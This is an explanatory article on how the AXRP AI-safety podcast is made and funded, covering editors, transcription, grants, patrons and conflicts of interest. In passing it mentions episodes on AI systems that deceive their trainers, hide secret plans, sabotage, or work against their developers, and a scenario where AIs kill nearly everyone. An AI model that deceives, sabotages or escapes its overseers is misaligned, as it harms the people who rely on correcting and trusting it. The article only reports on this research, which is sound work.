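# How the AXRP Podcast Is Made and Paid For

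## What is AXRP, and who does the work of making an episode?

AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast (pronounced "axe-urp"), is a series of long interviews with researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. "X-risk" is short for existential risk. Daniel Filan has hosted the show since it launched in December 2020. He explains on the website's *About* page that he talks with researchers about their papers, hoping to bring out why they wrote them and how the work might make an existential catastrophe from AI less likely. By that he means something that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's future potential.

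On the site's front page, Filan uses the word "research" where the *About* page has "papers". "Research" is broader and fits the recent episodes better. Of the four released between January and August 2026, two start from an academic paper, one from a blog post and one from a scenario about the next few years.

AXRP (2020) released the first interview, with Adam Gleave on training an AI agent to beat one particular opponent, on 11 December 2020. As of 7 September 2026, the newest was number 50, from the start of August. There were 59 interviews in all, because there is an episode 7.5 and nine episodes numbered 38.0 to 38.8 replace a single 38 (number 39 came out partway through those nine). The directory page radio.at's *AXRP* listed 63 items on the same date. The extra four are presumably Filan's announcements about things like a shop and a second podcast, since the site has exactly four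 of those.

The median episode lasted 1 hour 47 minutes as of June 2026, according to Play Podcasts' *AXRP*, another directory page, which listed roughly 100 hours of audio in total. The median may include announcements, which would lower it slightly. The five newest interviews run from 1 hour 47 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. The same directory describes the show as monthly, which was about right for 2024, its busiest year, with 17 items, but releases later became irregular. After episode 46 in August 2025, nothing came out until January 2026. Episodes 48 and 49 came out three days apart in February (AXRP, 2026), and episode 50 followed more than five months later.

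### How an episode gets made

Episode 50 is a good example to work through because it is recent and full-length. The guest was Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI companies build superhuman AI in 2027. In the ending its authors thought more likely, the AIs go on to kill nearly everyone.

Filan prepares by making notes, and he makes more of them during the interview. AXRP's *New Patreon tiers + MATS applications* (2024) offers pictures of both sets to patrons, the listeners who pay a monthly sum through the membership site Patreon. For everyone else, the evidence of preparation is in the questions. In Filan (2026), in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he already knows that the scenario forks into two endings, that numerical forecasts sit behind the story, and that the authors themselves rate one ending as more likely, so he can ask why they bothered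 to write the other. (He isn't reciting from the text. At one point he apologises in case he has misremembered it.)

Preparing for an episode sometimes reveals a gap in the guest's work. In episode 4, Filan (2021) told Evan Hubinger that Hubinger's paper on deceptive AI was mostly about what happens once a system in training has started to deceive its trainers. Filan said he didn't understand how training would ever produce a system that cared about anything beyond the training step it was in. Hubinger replied that this was very close to what he was then researching.

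Episodes also run long partly because Filan restates the guest's position at length in his own words and then asks whether he has it right. "Is that a fair summary?" he asked Gleave in the first episode (Filan, 2020). Nearly six years later he asked Lifland, "Is that roughly fair?" Lifland said it was pretty right, then added a new point, that the authors thought the specific goals the scenario gives its AIs were perhaps 10% or 20% likely. The restating takes time, but it draws information out of guests and helps listeners who haven't read the paper.

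Filan and Lifland recorded at FAR Labs, which belongs to the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. Kate Brunotts then edited the recording. Filan welcomes Lifland nine seconds into the finished episode. Introductions vary in length, and in *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) spends the first half-minute saying who the guest is and where to find the transcript, the Patreon page and the feedback form.

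Interviews also appear as videos on YouTube, with some patrons' names on screen at the end. It is unclear who edits the videos. At the end of episode 50, Filan credits one editor and no separate video editor, so Brunotts may edit both the audio and the video, or Filan or somebody uncredited may edit the video.

Amber Dawn Ace "helped with transcription", according to the credits, and Filan works on the transcripts too. The episode 50 transcript covers the whole conversation under 21 topic headings, with timestamps throughout so readers can jump from a passage to the matching moment in the audio.

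The notes published with the audio repeat those headings, link to the research discussed, and credit the illustrator Hamish Doodles for the episode's artwork. They also include corrections. After recording episode 49, the guest, Caspar Oesterheld, decided that an answer he gave two hours in was wrong on his current reading of the question. The notes include his explanation of the mistake, with the timestamp.

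When the episode comes out, most people will find it in a podcast app, and AXRP's *supporting the podcast* counts YouTube and Spotify among these. The transcript goes up on axrp.net at almost the same time. For three of the five newest episodes, the audio and the transcript have the same date. For the other two, including number 50, the transcript is dated one day later, possibly only because of time zones. Filan therefore seems to hold an episode back until its transcript is ready, so a slow transcript would delay the episode.

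Filan also posts the transcripts as a series on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, and on LessWrong, a related but broader forum. Readers sometimes argue with a transcript in the comments. Episode 4 drew ten comments on the Alignment Forum, and episode 2 drew none. Somebody has to edit every transcript, and some are as long as a short book. LessWrong lists reading times of 89 minutes for episode 40 and 107 minutes for episode 27, which is about keeping control of AI systems that may be working against their developers.

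### The people behind the credits

Filan has had three named editors. According to *About*, Finan Adamson edited from February 2021 to February 2022 and stayed on as audio consultant. Jack Garrett edited from March 2022 to October 2024 and also wrote the opening and closing music. Brunotts took over in October 2024. Ace has helped with transcription since August 2022.

The spoken credits fit these dates wherever one can compare them. Episode 4, from 17 February 2021, ends with a single sentence naming Adamson as editor. Adamson is still the editor on 2 December 2021, when Filan (2021) closes an interview with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. By 21 August 2022, in Filan (2022), in *17 - Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Garrett is editing, the themes are his, and Ace is helping with the transcript in what *About* gives as her first month. The credits of episode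 50, in August 2026, have Brunotts as editor, Ace on transcription and Garrett's themes still in use. (That last set confirms who edits now. It can't confirm that the handover from Garrett to Brunotts happened in October 2024, and for that month there is only Filan's statement.)

*About* doesn't mention Justis Mills, whom the December 2021 credits thank for help with transcription, eight months before Ace started. It is unclear how many episodes Mills worked on. Episode 4 has no transcription credit, so either Filan transcribed it himself or he hadn't yet started crediting others for this work.

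The first three episodes also have no editor on record. The interview with Gleave ends with Filan thanking his guest and listeners, without any credits, and Adamson's dates begin in February 2021, the month of episode 4. Filan is the most likely editor, since he was the only person visibly connected to the show at that point, but this is a guess.

Hamish Doodles, another contributor whom Filan leaves out of *About*, is credited for the art in the written notes to each of the five newest episodes, but not in the spoken credits of episode 50. His work for the show goes back at least to February 2023, when AXRP's *Store, Patreon, Video* announced his illustrated video of an excerpt from episode 14. In the excerpt, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy explains the "monotonicity principle", a technical point in her theory of how an AI could reason about its place in the physical world. Filan hoped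 the video would be "the first of many".

### Why the transcripts take so much work

Even with transcription software available, Filan finds that getting an AXRP transcript to a standard he doesn't find embarrassing takes a lot of time, and the transcripts give some idea of why.

Transcribing an episode is hard partly because some words can't be made out. The episode 4 transcript still has several words marked "inaudible", each with a timestamp, in the middle of arguments where a single word can matter. The vocabulary is also difficult. Episode 49 has a section on whether "ϵGroundedπBots" are inefficient, and only someone who has the paper open or knows the field could spell that correctly.

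Most of the work on a transcript comes from the way people talk. They repeat words, change direction mid-sentence and leave out nouns. A verbatim transcript would be nearly unreadable, but tidying it too freely risks misrepresenting the guest, which is serious when the guest is a researcher whom others will quote. Somebody therefore has to decide, line by line, what the speaker meant. In the episode 50 transcript, square brackets mark some of these decisions. When Lifland mentions "Daniel", the text adds the surname Kokotajlo, since the host is also called Daniel. When Lifland gives his co-author's median date for superintelligence, the year 2030 is in brackets, so whoever prepared the text had to work out which year he meant. These decisions add up over two hours and forty minutes of speech.

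In October 2022, Filan announced on AXRP a second podcast, The Filan Cabinet, on which he interviews whoever he wants about whatever he wants. The first three guests were a former congressional candidate, a Presbyterian pastor and a cryptocurrency developer. Listeners asked for a transcript of the sixth episode, a conversation with Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong. Filan declined because he estimated that a transcript would cost him about $270 and take two to four hours of his time, and he preferred to put out more episodes with less polish. He was then a PhD student, with AXRP as a side project to the PhD and The Filan Cabinet as a side project to AXRP.

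That estimate seems to be the only transcript price Filan has given in public. But it was a passing guess about one episode of the other show, and speech recognition has improved a good deal since. AXRP episodes may well cost more because they are so technical.

A listener, MondSemmel, eventually transcribed the Habryka episode. *Filan Cabinet Podcast with Oliver Habryka Transcript* has a timestamp on each section and on every phrase that was hard to make out, so that readers can check those phrases against the audio. MondSemmel started with speech-recognition software, then went over everything by hand, found the text very hard to read with all the filler words left in, and edited it again. The job took far more effort than MondSemmel had expected. The asking price had been $200, or $40 an hour if that came to less. Filan offered to contribute $30 of his own, and Habryka's organisation,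 Lightcone Infrastructure, said it would pay.

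## Who has paid for AXRP, and how much?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave 97% of the money known to have gone into AXRP, through three of the four known grants. The LTFF was part of EA Funds, a grantmaking body in the effective altruism movement, and often paid individuals rather than organisations. The other grant came from Lightspeed Grants, a fast grant programme that started in June 2023. Listeners have been able to contribute since February 2023, but Filan's announcements about their support don't include totals.

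| When | Funder | Sum | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | LTFF | $5,280 | Audio editing, transcription and recording space |
| Between January 2022 and April 2023 | LTFF | $23,544 | 12 episodes, including Filan's time, hosting, editing and transcription |
| 2023 | Lightspeed Grants | $2,200 | None given |
| April 2024 | LTFF | $44,802 | 18 episodes |
| All four | | $75,826 | |

The April 2024 figure comes from a third party's list of grants, so it is less certain than the other three, which come from the funders' own reports.

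### What the grants come to per episode

The $23,544 grant works out to $1,962 per episode and the $44,802 grant to about $2,489, 27% more. The reason for the increase is unclear. Filan may have asked for more pay, his editor and transcriber may have charged more, or each episode may have involved more work.

Each figure is what a funder agreed to pay for episodes Filan hadn't yet made, not the full cost of an episode. He could have spent more or less, and he could add money from patrons. Some help was also free or in kind, and the main example is FAR.AI's part in recording. The $23,544 covered Filan's time, but the LTFF didn't publish his hours or rate, so he may have worked many unpaid hours.

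Filan once guessed that a transcript for his other podcast would cost about $270. If an AXRP transcript cost the same, it would take up about a seventh of the $1,962, leaving nearly $1,700 for editing, hosting and Filan himself.

This comparison should exclude the $5,280 grant because it had no episode count attached and paid for technical support but not for Filan's time. Spread over ten episodes, for example, it would come to $528 each, far less than an episode actually cost.

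The two grants with episode counts cover 30 episodes between them, about half of the 59 interviews AXRP had released by August 2026. Dividing all the known grant money by all 59 gives about $1,285 per interview. (That average includes the nine interviews numbered 38.0 to 38.8, and the last of those runs for only 21 minutes.)

Filan has almost certainly finished the 18 episodes he received money for in April 2024. His episode list has 13 interviews from the Patreon announcement of September 2024 through episode 49, not counting the 38.0 to 38.8 series, and episode 50 makes 14. He would have needed only four more between April and September 2024, and the show put out 17 items that year. The last known grant dates from April 2024, so the most recent episodes probably depended on leftover money, patrons, unpaid work or a grant that isn't widely known.

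### Why the LTFF paid

Asya Bergal, then chair of the Long-Term Future Fund, explained Filan's $5,280 grant in the fund's *May 2021* (2021) report. AXRP was only a few months old at the time. The fund gave out about $1.65 million in that round, and only two of the grants were smaller than his.

Bergal had listened to or read several episodes. She thought Filan asked good questions and got researchers to talk about interesting parts of their work. Her main argument was that informal talk can give people something they don't get from papers or, to a lesser extent, from blog posts. She had sometimes understood research better from a talk than from the paper, and gave the example of a talk by Jared Kaplan on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve as they get bigger and train on more data. At least one AXRP listener seemed to have had the same experience with the podcast.

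She also thought that conversation shows better than published work why people did their research and how confident they are in one conclusion compared with another. Lifland's admission in episode 50 that his scenario's specific AI goals were unlikely is a good example, since readers of a vivid story could easily think its authors were surer than that.

Bergal had less evidence about the audience. Filan reported 200 to 400 downloads per episode as of early March 2021. According to a guide Bergal consulted, this put AXRP in the top 10% to 25% of podcasts. She called the figure "a pretty dubious measure of podcast performance" and thought it was too early to know how well the show would do. Still, the downloads and the anecdotes from people who had found the show useful were enough for her to approve the grant.

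She was right to doubt the measure. Most podcasts have tiny audiences, so a high rank among them doesn't mean much. A download also doesn't show that anybody listened, let alone learned anything. Who listens matters a lot too for a show like AXRP. Three hundred people who work on AI safety, or might soon, could easily be worth more to the LTFF than thirty thousand who are mildly curious.

Elsewhere in the same report, Adam Gleave, another of the fund's managers, wrote about a different grant that he would be very excited to buy an extra hour of a typical junior AI safety researcher's time for $50. (Gleave had been AXRP's first guest, and he and his fellow manager Oliver Habryka stayed out of the vote on Filan's application.) At that rate, $1,962 buys about 39 hours. If an episode has 200 to 400 downloads, between one in ten and one in five of them would have to be worth an extra hour to a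 researcher for the episode to justify its cost. That seems achievable if most listeners are researchers and much harder if they aren't. Neither Bergal nor Gleave did this calculation, and it combines a 2021 audience with a later budget, so it only gives a sense of scale.

For the $23,544 grant, Bergal repeated her case for informal conversation almost word for word in the report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *April 2023*. This time Filan had also sent survey data on how people rated AXRP against other AI alignment resources. Bergal didn't look at it closely, since she already leaned fairly strongly towards funding the show. So the published case for the larger grant adds very little to the case for the smaller one. (I don't think that makes it a bad decision, since $23,544 was well below the average grant in that period and she already knew the work.)

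In the same report, Habryka wrote up a $100,000 grant to Vanessa Kosoy, whose work is so technical that he hadn't found anyone who could explain it to him in a fairly straightforward way. He had heard that her AXRP interview was a better place to start than earlier material. This evidence is secondhand, but it describes the kind of benefit Bergal hoped for.

When Habryka launched Lightspeed Grants in June 2023, he listed seven existing grants that he considered particularly good examples of what he wanted to fund. The $23,544 grant for AXRP was first on the list and the second smallest of the seven.

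### The small grant and the large one

Lightspeed then gave AXRP only $2,200, in two parts of $1,200 and $1,000. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and Lightspeed's largest funder. Only two Lightspeed grants on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list (2023) are smaller. Habryka had invited requests from $5,000 to $5 million, so Filan presumably asked for more than he got.

The way Lightspeed divided its money may explain the odd sum. Under its method, the S-Process, each evaluator estimates how much good a project would do with its next dollar, and how quickly that benefit shrinks as the project gets more. An algorithm then has the evaluators take turns giving money to the project they think would do the most good with it. A project can end up with a couple of thousand dollars if an evaluator likes it but thinks the next thousand would do more good elsewhere. I'm guessing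 that this happened to AXRP, because the list gives the grant's purpose only as "TBD". The list calls the project "Filan AI Risk Podcast", which is clearly AXRP, since AXRP's support page names Lightspeed as a past funder.

The $44,802 grant is the largest of the four, and the LTFF doesn't seem to have published its reasons for making it. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) discusses six of the 141 grants the fund paid out in those eleven months, and AXRP isn't among them. A grant made in April 2024 would fall just outside that period. LTFF money had become harder to get by then. The fund accepted 19.3% of applications in those eleven months, down from 37.4% in the period before.

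The fund gave one of the six grants to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety for a much larger audience than AXRP's. He received $121,575 for a year of videos and other outreach. His videos typically got between 100,000 and 200,000 views, although he had released only one in the previous year or so.

### The LTFF closes

EA Funds closed the LTFF, AXRP's main funder, in August 2026. *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* confirms that the fund no longer takes applications or donations. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), one of the LTFF's managers explains that he and his colleagues had other valuable work to do, and that many more funders support AI safety now than when the LTFF began in 2017. He also found that unusual grants took a lot of time and created legal risk for the fund's parent organisation. His examples include grants to individuals,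 which is how the LTFF had funded AXRP.

The managers had roughly $3.7 million left. They decided to spend about three-quarters of it on existing applications and similar projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that Habryka started. Lightcone Commons also uses the S-Process, and Tallinn is again one of its funders. The remaining quarter goes to the Transformative AI Fund, a successor at EA Funds.

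Filan could apply to either, but AXRP may be an awkward fit for the successor. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026) describes funding that is early-stage, fast and tolerant of failure, and AXRP is nearly six years old. But the fund also supports efforts to build up the AI safety field, which could include a podcast that explains research to newcomers.

### What listeners pay, and what they get

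Filan started asking listeners for money in February 2023, when AXRP announced a Patreon page, a Ko-fi page for one-off donations, and a store selling t-shirts, hoodies and stickers. In June 2023, AXRP told listeners they had a week left to buy laptop stickers, sweaters and (in the US) jigsaw puzzles before the store closed. Filan didn't give a reason for closing it.

The Patreon rewards have become more generous. In June 2023, patrons had to pay $20 a month to see Filan's notes. For $50, they also had a "currently very high" chance of hearing their names at the end of an episode, which suggests few people were paying that much. By September 2024, according to AXRP, the notes cost $5 a month. Patrons paying $20 also saw their names on screen at the end of the videos, under "AXRPatrons". Those paying $50 were listed as "Super-patrons", and Filan now promised to thank them aloud. The interviews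 are free, and he has said they always will be.

On AXRP's support page, Filan explains that this money shows him and his funders whether people are getting value from the show, and that it makes his funding more varied. In the June 2023 announcement, he added that it helps him decide how much time to spend on AXRP. This partly answers Bergal's worry about downloads, since somebody who pays $5 a month for a free podcast probably does value it. But it can miss a lot of the benefit, because a student who changes research direction after one episode may never pay anything.

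He has also asked listeners directly. The June 2023 announcement linked to a short survey, with three required questions, about where listeners were in their careers and how the podcast could serve them better. The survey data Bergal had received must have come from an earlier survey, because her report covers grants only up to April 2023. Filan's list of posts on the website doesn't include results from either survey.

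Recent audience figures are scarce. In February 2026, the podcast app Castbox showed 82 subscribers and 1,733 plays, or about 29 for each of the 60 items it listed. Those numbers cover only one app, so they can't be compared with the 200 to 400 downloads of 2021. Filan describes his listener base as small enough that one person's feedback can really help him.

Moon FM's copies of the notes for episodes 40 to 49 all link to Patreon and Ko-fi, and none mentions a grant funder. Replacing the grants with patrons would be difficult. At $2,489 an episode, one episode a month would take about 50 patrons paying $50 a month each, or about 500 paying $5, before fees. At the pace of early 2026, four interviews in eight months, half as many patrons would be enough.

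## What part have FAR.AI and Filan's employers played?

FAR.AI has helped AXRP find guests and places to record. Filan's employers seem to have been much less involved. None is known to have paid for or controlled the show, though he has interviewed people connected with all of them.

### Nine interviews from one workshop

In autumn 2024, Filan recorded nine short AXRP interviews, numbered 38.0 to 38.8, at the Bay Area Alignment Workshop, a gathering of people who work on AI safety. Filan (2024) opens *38.0* by saying that FAR.AI runs the workshop, and he introduces 38.7 in the same words. The first guest, Zhijing Jin, talked about Harris and Trump as if voters still had to choose between them, so Filan probably recorded that interview before the US election of 5 November. The dates and lengths below come from Metacast's *AXRP*, a podcast directory page.

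| Episode | Guest | Subject | Released | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38.0 | Zhijing Jin | Whether language models understand cause and effect | 14 November 2024 | 23 |
| 38.1 | Alan Chan | Infrastructure for AI agents | 16 November 2024 | 25 |
| 38.2 | Jesse Hoogland | Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn | 27 November 2024 | 18 |
| 38.3 | Erik Jenner | Planning ahead in a chess-playing network | 12 December 2024 | 24 |
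| 38.4 | Shakeel Hashim | AI journalism | 5 January 2025 | 24 |
| 38.5 | Adrià Garriga-Alonso | Detecting AIs with secret plans | 20 January 2025 | 28 |
| 38.6 | Joel Lehman | Positive visions of AI | 24 January 2025 | 15 |
| 38.7 | Anthony Aguirre | The Future of Life Institute | 9 February 2025 | 23 |
| 38.8 | David Duvenaud | Testing AIs for sabotage, and society after human-level AI | 1 March 2025 | 21 |

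The nine together last 3 hours 21 minutes. Episode *44* (Filan, 2025), an interview with a single guest, the legal scholar Peter Salib, is almost exactly as long.

The short interviews are also looser. Filan asked Aguirre about a research programme that aims for provable guarantees of safety, and admitted that he hadn't read the position paper on it. For a full-length episode, he has usually read the relevant paper. In episode *47* (Filan 2026), he knew his guest David Rein's paper well enough to correct him on the name of a file in one of its examples.

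Time was also short. Near the end of 38.0, Jin described an experiment in which AI agents shared a limited resource in a simulated village, and many of them used it up early on. In a longer episode, Filan would surely have asked a string of questions about the set-up. Instead he said "Wow. Seems bad", explained that the time he had booked was nearly over, and thanked Jin.

Filan still got some good answers. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, and also started Metaculus, a forecasting site. When Filan asked how useful Metaculus had been to the institute, Aguirre said "surprisingly little". He explained that the exact probabilities rarely changed a decision, but working out a precise question often helped.

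Readers were less interested in the short interviews, at least on LessWrong. The median workshop transcript listed on Filan's profile there had 12 points from readers' votes, compared with 23 for the eight full-length episodes. But the median workshop transcript took about a fifth as long to read and was presumably much less work to edit.

What FAR.AI mainly supplied was the guests, all in one place. Aguirre told Filan that the programme at these workshops usually matters less than meeting people in person and "who you can corner in various breaks". Filan seems to have used the workshop in just this way. Between 4 October 2024 and 28 March 2025, he released only one full-length episode, number 39, so most of what listeners heard in those six months came from the workshop. (He might have recorded more long episodes if he hadn't had the short ones to edit.)

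It's unclear whether FAR.AI also provided a room, equipment or travel. In the credits of episodes 38.0 and 38.7, Filan thanks his editor, his transcriber, the LTFF and a patron, but doesn't mention FAR.AI. He names it in the introductions, and the written notes link to its website and X account.

FAR.AI therefore got some publicity in return. Filan also asked Jin and Aguirre how they were finding the workshop, and both praised it, but people interviewed during an event tend to do so, so their praise is weak evidence of its quality. FAR.AI may also have influenced who appeared on AXRP, because Filan could only choose from the people who were there. Nothing public suggests that FAR.AI picked his guests from among them or saw his questions beforehand.

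### Recording at FAR Labs

Filan has also recorded at least four full-length episodes at FAR Labs, FAR.AI's office in Berkeley: number 44, released in June 2025, and numbers 47, 48 and 50, all released in 2026. Episodes can come out long after he records them. He recorded episode 47 in late September 2025, warned during the conversation that editing might take him a while, and released it more than three months later.

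Whether Filan pays to use the office isn't public. In the credits of episodes 44 and 47, he names FAR Labs as the recording location and thanks the LTFF and a patron for financial support in a separate sentence, so FAR.AI seems to contribute space rather than money. That would have some value, because recording space was one of the costs he asked the LTFF to cover in 2021. Still, a quiet room in Berkeley should be easier to replace than an editor or a workshop full of potential guests.

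By episode 48, in February 2026, Filan no longer credited the LTFF, possibly because its last known grant, for 18 episodes, had run out. He thanked only patrons for their support, and FAR Labs was the only organisation he named. If the nine workshop interviews count as one episode, there are 18 episodes from number 30 to number 47, and number 30 came out at the end of April 2024, the month of the grant. The match could be a coincidence, since neither Filan nor the LTFF has said which episode was the first under that grant.

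### Filan's jobs while making the show

Filan started AXRP as a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at UC Berkeley. In June 2021, CHAI's *Two New AXRP Episodes* described him as a CHAI student and AXRP as his podcast. He finished the PhD in 2024.

By September 2024 Filan was working for MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. He became a senior research manager there, and described the podcast at the time as a side project.

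He then moved to METR, which measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. On 3 February 2026, METR's page *Daniel Filan* listed him as a member of technical staff working on risk assessment. By 13 June, METR had changed this to "former technical staff". He hasn't publicly announced a new employer. Episode 50 came out in August, after he had left METR.

These dates show when someone described Filan as holding a job, not when he started or left it, so the jobs may overlap or have gaps between them.

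AXRP has probably belonged to Filan throughout. CHAI and METR both called it his podcast, and Filan mentions no employer on the show's *About* page. The LTFF's 2021 grants also suggest that the show was separate from CHAI. The fund gave Filan $5,280 for the podcast in the same round that it gave CHAI $48,000 to hire research engineers. If AXRP had been a CHAI project, CHAI could have requested the podcast money itself, but Filan applied under his own name.

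CHAI helped the podcast a little by announcing episodes on its website. Neither Filan nor any of his employers has said whether an employer gave other non-financial help, such as flexible hours.

### When the same people fund, host and appear

Adam Gleave has had more roles around AXRP than almost anyone. He was the first guest, and he was one of the LTFF's three regular managers when the fund made its first grant to Filan. He later led FAR.AI, which ran the workshop and owns the office where Filan has recorded.

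Gleave and Habryka, both regular managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, recused themselves from the final discussion and vote on the 2021 grant. The fund gave no reason in its report.

Having been a guest on the podcast probably wasn't enough to require a fund manager's recusal. Evan Hubinger, a temporary manager in that round, had been the guest on episode 4 about six weeks before the payout date, yet the recusal note on Filan's grant doesn't name him. Hubinger did stay out of the decision on Adam Shimi, a researcher he was mentoring for about an hour a week. So the fund may have asked managers to recuse themselves over ties closer than an interview, and perhaps Gleave and Habryka knew Filan well. This is a guess, and the fund may not have applied one rule to everyone.

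The recusals left Asya Bergal as the only regular manager who could vote, alongside up to three temporary managers. This avoided the most obvious danger, that somebody would vote to give money to a friend. Both recused men could still have influenced the decision, because the fund mentions recusal only from the vote and the *final* discussion, and Bergal had to work with them afterwards. Still, this seems like reasonable caution for a grant of about $5,000.

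A recusal also applies only to a single decision. It didn't stop Habryka from later citing AXRP's second LTFF grant as a good example, though he did so in public, where others could disagree.

Listeners might wonder whether Filan chooses guests he has ties to or questions them too gently. Recusals at a fund don't address those concerns, so listeners have to rely on what he tells them. He names the LTFF in the credits of the episodes it supported, but he doesn't list who funds his guests there, and sometimes the funder is the same. For instance, Alex Turner received $30,000 in the LTFF round that first funded AXRP and was later the guest on episode 11.

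Turner was also one of five former guests Filan named as mentors when he advertised MATS to his listeners in September 2024. The others were Hubinger, Buck Shlegeris, Scott Emmons and Stephen Casper. Filan said applications for the winter programme would close on 6 October. Hubinger returned to the show two months after the announcement to discuss his research at Anthropic.

Filan disclosed that he worked for MATS and so was "not totally neutral". He also wrote that MATS wasn't paying him to advertise it and that he thought it was a great programme. This is a good disclosure because it covers both the job and the lack of a fee. An employee usually benefits if his employer attracts strong applicants, so a listener who heard only that the notice was unpaid might have wrongly thought Filan had nothing to gain.

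Listeners can't judge from the disclosure whether MATS is right for them or how much to discount his praise. But they could check some of that praise by listening to hours of conversation with five of the mentors before deciding whether to apply.

Such ties would be hard to avoid altogether. AI safety was a small field when the show began, and a host who refused to interview people he had worked with or who shared a funder with him would have lost many of the obvious guests. In his interview with Aguirre for the workshop series, for example, Filan recalled going to one of the earlier gatherings that Aguirre's institute had run, on a tropical island, and said that it was "quite fun".

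Episode 47 is a harder case because of its timing. Rein works at METR, and the episode is about METR's best-known research, which tracks AI progress by how long a task takes a skilled person. The episode came out on 3 January 2026, and METR was listing Filan as staff a month later. He doesn't mention a job at METR in the introduction or the credits, and AXRP doesn't mention one in the written notes.

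Filan may not yet have worked at METR when he recorded the interview, more than three months before its release. He asked Rein what he might see "out of METR in the next year or so", and referred to "you and your colleagues at METR". In both remarks he sounds like an outsider, although a host might speak this way for the listeners' sake.

Filan asked Rein some critical questions. He worried that METR's method could make tasks of very different difficulty look alike. Multiplying two numbers by hand and solving a certain kind of differential equation might each take a few minutes for people who know how, he said, but the second seems harder. He also asked why nearly all the tasks he had heard about involved programming. Rein called the first question fantastic and accepted that the focus on software could make AI systems look more capable than they are in general. METR hasn't published the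 date Filan joined, so outsiders can't tell whether he had anything to disclose.
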